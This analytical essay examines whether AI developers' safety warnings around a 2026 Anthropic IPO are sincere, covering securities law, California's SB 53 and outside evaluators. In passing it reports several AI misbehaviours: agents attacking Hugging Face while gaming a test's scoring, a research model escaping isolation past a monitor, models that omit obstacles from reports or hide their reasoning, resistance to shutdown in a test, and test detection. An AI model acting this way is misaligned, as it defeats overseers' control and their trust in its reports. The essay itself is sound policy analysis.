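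OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company promoted better slides and spreadsheets, and a lower cost than Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. OpenAI also charged 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. It didn't present the model as a dangerous one that it had finally brought under control. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to take some attention away from Anthropic, but by offering a useful product rather than by alarming people.

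The new model only partly solved the earlier problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI reduced these omissions in its coding product by adding instructions. A critic might conclude that OpenAI lowered its standard for release when a rival was about to go public. But GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI withheld, may have been much worse, since OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 instead.

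In August, Anthropic passed up an easy chance to promote an unreleased model. In a risk report, it described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it never meant to release, and that this was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing for an IPO at the time. If it thought investors would value it more for having a model too dangerous to release, it could have described Model 2 that way, and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

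### Commercial pressure to release sooner

Most of the known commercial pressure on safety work has been to release models faster. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

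Anthropic weakened a promise for a similar reason. In February 2026 it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause development when protections weren't ready, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation (TBPN Digest, 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, since a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first made the promise.

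Refusing a customer's demands can lose a developer business almost at once. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when Anthropic wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. Customers also push developers to make their models refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals.

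Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to explain why a developer might spend too little on safety even when its customers want more. One developer sells access to an AI model, and several competing firms build products with it. The firms pay when the AI makes mistakes, such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice. More safety training reduces these costs, but each addition helps less than the last:

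**cost per unit of output = *a* + *b* / *n*^β**

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the cost of avoidable mistakes, and β is how quickly training reduces those mistakes.

For example, suppose that if the developer spends *n* million dollars, mistakes cost the firms a total of $100 million divided by the square root of *n*. The combined cost is lowest when the developer spends about $13.6 million, which leaves the firms with $27 million of mistakes. But the developer has to bargain with the firms over its fees. If it can recover only half of what they save, it will spend about $8.5 million and leave them with $34 million of mistakes. These figures are invented, but the developer in Tsoy's model may underinvest for the same reason. Competition has the opposite effect on the firms, which generally spend more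 on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The model covers everyday mistakes, not catastrophes, so it applies better to GPT-6.1 than to Mythos. In its main version, the developer's own reputation doesn't suffer. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so it has more reason to fix such mistakes than the developer in the model.

The pressure from customers and rivals to release models quickly is much stronger evidence that developers' delays are sincere than that their warnings are. A developer that delays a model is resisting that pressure, so it is more likely to have a real reason. But a developer can warn about a model's dangers and release it the next day, getting both the publicity and the sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* made roughly this complaint in June.

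### Calls to slow the whole industry

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's stated reasons for the change of mind were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

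Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

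Some people, including Gary Marcus, dismissed the essay as marketing before the IPO. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists this among the many readings of it but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. As marketing, the essay was risky. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its filing, accept a lower valuation or postpone the sale. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's previous funding round, answered that "the market knows how to price risk". Gerstner had a large investment to protect, but the sale went ahead.

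A call for everybody to slow down is weaker evidence of sincerity than slowing down alone. Suppose two developers each earn $100 billion a year and each spend $80 billion trying to overtake the other. If both halve that spending, customers still have to buy from one of them, and each company is $40 billion better off. If only one company cuts its spending, it may lose its customers. A developer that didn't believe its own warnings could therefore favour a joint slowdown.

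Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a legal waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver.

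The lawsuit treats the calls as meaningful promises, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are empty marketing. A cartel might use outside evaluators to check that its members had slowed down, but it would be unlikely to invite those evaluators to report its accidents. Still, if slowing down together saved the companies money, they would have a commercial motive unrelated to impressing investors.

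A developer could also support a joint slowdown without expecting one. President Trump rejected the idea, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. What the companies gave up on their own is therefore more informative:

| Company | What it gave up | Why this may have cost little |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some secrecy, by admitting evaluators; at least six weeks of training on its next model | It kept selling its existing models, and the IPO went ahead |
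| OpenAI | Some secrecy; training time during two pauses; 50 days of sales of a new Astra | It kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and the second pause ended by 1 October |
| SpaceXAI | Nothing that Musk announced in the reply to Amodei | Agreeing was free |

OpenAI's training pauses are the most convincing evidence that it means its warnings. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face. The second began after a research model that was supposed to be offline used a flaw in its network settings to reach a public chatbot on 20 September. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Idle chips are expensive, which makes the pauses more credible, but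 a company whose models keep escaping also has practical reasons to stop and repair its systems.

Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is less impressive as a sacrifice. He said safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", but the company had already let people know that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027. The Hindustan Times article presents the remark as a dig at Anthropic. In Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, Marcus thinks OpenAI's repeated postponements may be a sign of financial weakness, and compares the company with WeWork, the office-sharing company that abandoned its IPO in 2019.

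Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, after it had raised money in its IPO. The timing may look suspicious, because Anthropic called for a slowdown when it needed investors and made its most expensive known sacrifice when it needed them less. But a company that wanted to impress investors with its restraint would have announced the delay before selling them shares. An Anthropic spokesperson had also told Axios, six days before the announcement, that the company had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

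Anthropic's lobbying is harder for its defenders to explain. In October someone leaked a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz judged the draft similar to the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, but weaker. He also thought Anthropic's first explanations made things worse. A weaker bill may have a better chance of passing, and it could still be stricter than current law. But if Anthropic asks for less regulation in private than its public statements suggest, people have good reason to doubt how much it is willing to give up.

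### Tobacco, oil and weapons

Defenders often point out that other industries don't advertise the dangers of their products. Tobacco is their best example. In 1954 American cigarette companies ran a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product".

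Oil companies behaved similarly. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists had made since the 1970s were accurate. Exxon still spent years publicly questioning the science. Companies in both industries expressed more alarm in private documents than in public statements. If AI developers were exaggerating, they should express less alarm in private than in public. The messages from the Musk lawsuit don't show this, but most of them date from OpenAI's early years, so they can't establish what anyone believed about Mythos.

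Nvidia is closer to the tobacco and oil companies. It sells the chips that AI developers use, so it gains as much as anyone from investment in AI. Yet in September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dismissing warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". If fear reliably increased investment in AI, Huang would have had a strong reason to encourage it. But Nvidia may have more to lose from regulation, since a limit on training would directly reduce its sales.

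Weapons makers are the obvious exception to the defenders' claim. A missile company advertises how far its missiles fly and how much they destroy, because the buyer decides where to aim them. Anthropic's warning about Mythos partly resembled such advertising, since many customers wanted the ability it warned about.

No weapons maker advertises that its shells sometimes explode in the barrel. That is the better comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra and for the models that Axios's sources said were hiding their reasoning, because a customer can't direct a model that ignores its instructions. The comparison with other industries is therefore fairly good evidence that developers mean their warnings that they can't control their own models, but poor evidence that they mean their warnings about misuse.

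## What law and outside evaluators can check

American law punishes some kinds of false statement much more heavily than others, so it matters where a developer makes a safety claim. An executive who falsely says on a podcast that a new model is frightening risks very little, but could face a lawsuit over a false statement in a prospectus.

### False statements in a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an IPO sue if the prospectus misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue if the company left out a fact that it had to disclose or that was needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who signed and the banks that managed the sale can be liable too, unless they investigated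 properly.

Buyers can recover at most the difference between the IPO price and what the shares are later worth. Anthropic's IPO covered 1.127 billion shares at $83. If investors discovered a serious falsehood and the price fell to $73, the claims could reach about $11 billion, less any part of the fall that had other causes.

Blog posts and interviews mostly come under Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in connection with the sale of shares in any company, public or private. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in May 2026 could sue under it if the Mythos announcement had deceived them. But they would have to prove that Anthropic misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on what it said, and that they lost money as a result. The shares have since risen, so these investors would struggle to show a loss.

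Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also read a prospectus before the sale. The National Law Review says they may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about a risk, and that Anthropic made five confidential amendments before publishing its prospectus. The review isn't an endorsement, and Anthropic had to state on the cover that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, which here probably means mid-December. These letters may show whether officials questioned what Anthropic wrote about safety.

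### Publicity before a share sale

US law also limits what a company can say before it sells shares, to keep the company from stirring up demand before investors have proper information. If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to get their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the interview to its prospectus.

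Anthropic published its June notice of a possible IPO under Rule 135, which allows only basic facts. The notice was a few sentences long and didn't mention safety or any particular model.

However, a company may keep publishing ordinary product news for customers. It may also speak fairly freely more than 30 days before it files, as long as it doesn't mention the share sale. Anthropic announced Mythos 55 days before it submitted even a confidential draft, so critics have little basis for objecting to that announcement under the publicity rules.

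### Facts, opinions and reasons

Courts distinguish checkable claims from "puffery", which is praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that it was "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nobody could easily prove that false. Other safety statements are easier to test:

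| Type of statement | Example | What could show that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | The company cares deeply about safety | Almost nothing |
| Distant warning | Advanced AI could endanger humanity | Almost nothing for many years |
| Opinion | This model is too dangerous to release | Messages showing that managers didn't believe it |
| Reason | The company withheld the model because of hacking | Records showing that another reason decided the matter |
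| Fact | The model tried to resist shutdown in a test | The records of the test |

An opinion can be wrong without being a false statement. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court decided that a company may be liable if it didn't hold the opinion it expressed, or left out facts about the opinion's basis that would have changed how investors understood it. A developer that called its model too dangerous to release while hiding tests that found it harmless could therefore be liable.

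Stated reasons are harder to challenge. In *Virginia Bankshares* (1991), a case about directors who recommended a buyout, the court accepted that a false reason could mislead shareholders. But it decided that a hidden motive was not enough by itself. The directors' statements about the deal must also have been false or misleading. The court later took the same view of prospectuses.

If Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly to impress investors but described the model's hacking abilities accurately, shareholders who sued over the hidden motive would probably lose. Securities law is therefore much more useful for testing whether a danger was real than for finding out why a company acted.

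A company can still be held liable for a statement that is true but leaves out something important. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, potentially giving up near-term revenue, according to NDTV Profit. If Anthropic also lacked the chips to earn that revenue, and investors would have cared, leaving this out could have misled them. Because of this legal risk, the explanation is somewhat stronger evidence in a prospectus than it would be in a blog post.

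### Why companies list so many risks

Lawyers usually list many more risks in a prospectus than the SEC requires, because courts often reject claims over a missed forecast if the company had specifically warned about what went wrong. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so the warnings matter even more in an IPO prospectus.

Suppose a risk has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion lawsuit, and a warning would prevent that lawsuit. The warning is then worth $10 million to the company. In a $93.5 billion IPO, the company gains by including it unless it lowers the price by more than about a hundredth of a percent. So a company would include the warning even if it was hardly worried about the risk.

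Shareholders who bought after an exaggerated warning would also find it hard to sue. If the warning lowered the share price, they paid less than they should have. They would need to show that it raised the price, which critics believe but nobody has demonstrated. So a company's lawyers have much more reason to fear omitting a danger than overstating one.

Lawyers have to be careful not to present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of users' data this way. Anthropic avoided this problem by telling investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

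Journalists made much of the length of Anthropic's list, but they were counting different versions:

| Document | Pages of risk factors | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, confidential draft seen in September | About 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, public version of 26 October | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| Anthropic, November version | 97 | Not reported | |
| SpaceX, which listed in June | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

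The September and SpaceX figures come from Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Other reporters counted 90 or 94 pages in October and 37 for SpaceX, presumably because they started and stopped counting in different places. The list grew by about 17 pages, but its share of the document didn't clearly rise.

The length of Anthropic's 93-page list of risks is weak evidence of either candour or marketing. The comparison with SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI, shows that companies have some choice about how much to write. But Anthropic needs pages to explain its almost total dependence on AI, its unusual voting structure and its court fight with the Pentagon. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, also told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

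### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. That sentence gave no probability, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

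Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If Anthropic had wanted to use extinction to excite investors, it could have included that figure in the passage. Mowshowitz complains that the passage mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that understating the danger would carry its own legal risk, because Hubinger had publicly contradicted any such reassurance. Anthropic's cautious sentence looks like a compromise between these pressures.

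NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. Anthropic also warned that people may discover some abilities only after release, which could force it to withdraw or retrain a model at considerable cost. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes this passage. A company that expects to miss some dangers has a legitimate reason to delay a model even when its tests look good.

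Anthropic was just as open about the commercial pressure against delay, telling investors that customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter. If so, a long delay to a major model could be very expensive. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

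Anthropic has acknowledged that a model may detect when it is being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model could behave well because it detects the test. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones about ability, since a model is unlikely to break into a test network by accident.

Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety, though it had said in September that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. Investors could reasonably ask for a regular figure, because publishing one would not help an attacker. By contrast, investors can use later events to check Anthropic's November statement, quoted by Rijo, that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

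### Exaggerated AI and exaggerated danger

Regulators have punished companies for overstating their AI, a practice often called AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misstated how they used AI. In April 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

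A false warning could break the same rules. Suppose a developer tells investors that its model is too dangerous to release because it broke into 50 test networks, when it broke into only five. The developer has overstated what its product can do, and it is no defence that the ability is frightening. The authorities would still have to show that the claim was material and that the developer was at fault.

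Selective reporting would be much harder to punish. The Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie* (2024) that leaving out information violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. Anthropic's failure to give an overall false-positive rate for Mythos in April would probably not meet that test, especially since it published the results of outside checks in May. No case against a frontier developer for exaggerating a danger is publicly known.

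The largest recent case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI falsely promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations.

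The case also shows how a government might obtain a developer's internal records. California's attorney general issued a subpoena in September, but says OpenAI supplied mainly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the lawsuit proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over more. Elon Musk's lawsuit brought out the early messages between OpenAI's founders in this way.

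### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 directly regulates safety statements, whether or not anyone is selling shares. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

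The ban covers false statements that exaggerate a risk as well as those that downplay it, so it is relevant to the critics' argument. If a developer delayed a model because it lacked chips but said the delay was to control a catastrophic risk, it might be making a false statement about how it manages that risk.

But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. In the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a false claim about how much a model helps human hackers might fall outside the ban. The law also covers only models trained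 with more than 10^26 computing operations, although a smaller model could be dangerous.

Developers also have a good defence, because legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer that sincerely overestimated a danger would be protected if it had reasonable grounds, but might not be otherwise.

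Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and only from a large developer. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to another California Legislature analysis. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably hurt a developer more than the fine. No penalty or court ruling under the false-statement clause is publicly known, and the cover of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead.

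One objection in a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that companies may find it safest not to mention catastrophic risk at all. They could avoid the subject in interviews, but large developers must still publish safety frameworks and reports on new models.

They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). These summaries are confidential, but they could be very useful to an investigator. If a developer told the state that a model posed little risk and told the public a few weeks later that it was terrifying, the difference would be good evidence of exaggeration.

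### Evaluators inside the companies

Lawyers usually examine a statement after something has gone wrong, but outside evaluators can examine a model before its release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

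| Evaluators | What they may see | What they may publish | Could they examine the reasons for a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Their own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Perhaps, if they can see the launch discussions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | What each agreement covers | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Only if the agreement covers it |
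| UK and US government institutes | Mainly models that developers submit voluntarily | Test results, as the UK institute did for Mythos | Not through tests of the model |

Employee-like access is much better than testing a finished model from outside. But most employees can't read board minutes or messages to bankers, especially before an IPO, and METR's staff may not be able to either. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

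Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners can demand records by law, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing centre, told the Associated Press that AI companies were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre, Hindustan Times reports.

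METR has shown that outsiders can investigate motives when they have the right records. After the Hugging Face attack, it examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). No evaluator is known to have examined executives' messages about a delayed model in the same way.

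### A record that would separate safety from money

A developer that wanted people to believe its reasons for a delay could prepare the evidence in advance. Before the final tests, it would write down what the model and its safeguards had to achieve for release, such as blocking 99% of a fixed set of attacks. It would also write a forecast of how many customers it could serve on the planned launch date. It would give both documents to an evaluator and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each.

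The evaluator would then add the dated test results. If the developer postponed the launch, the evaluator could compare them with the forecast:

| | Enough chips for the launch | Too few chips for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the safety criteria | Safety explains the delay | Either reason would have been enough |
| Model passes the safety criteria | Something else caused the delay | The shortage explains the delay |

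The bottom-left result would look worst for the developer, but it wouldn't prove that the company delayed the release because of investors. The model might have been unreliable, or a rival might have been about to launch. The evaluator would need to read what the company told investors and bankers about the delay, and check whether the people who decided on it had discussed the share price. The evaluator could publish a short conclusion without revealing the messages.

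Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the company generally can't give important information to selected investors without also making it public. Its future communications about delays should therefore be easier to study than those from May 2026, when it was raising money privately.

Tests can reveal dangers nobody had thought of, so a developer would sometimes have to change its criteria. It could record each change and the reason for it before running further tests. A dishonest company might still set vague criteria, or keep its real reasons out of writing once it knew an evaluator would read them. The capacity forecasts would be harder to fake, because the company also relies on them to plan billions of dollars of chip purchases.
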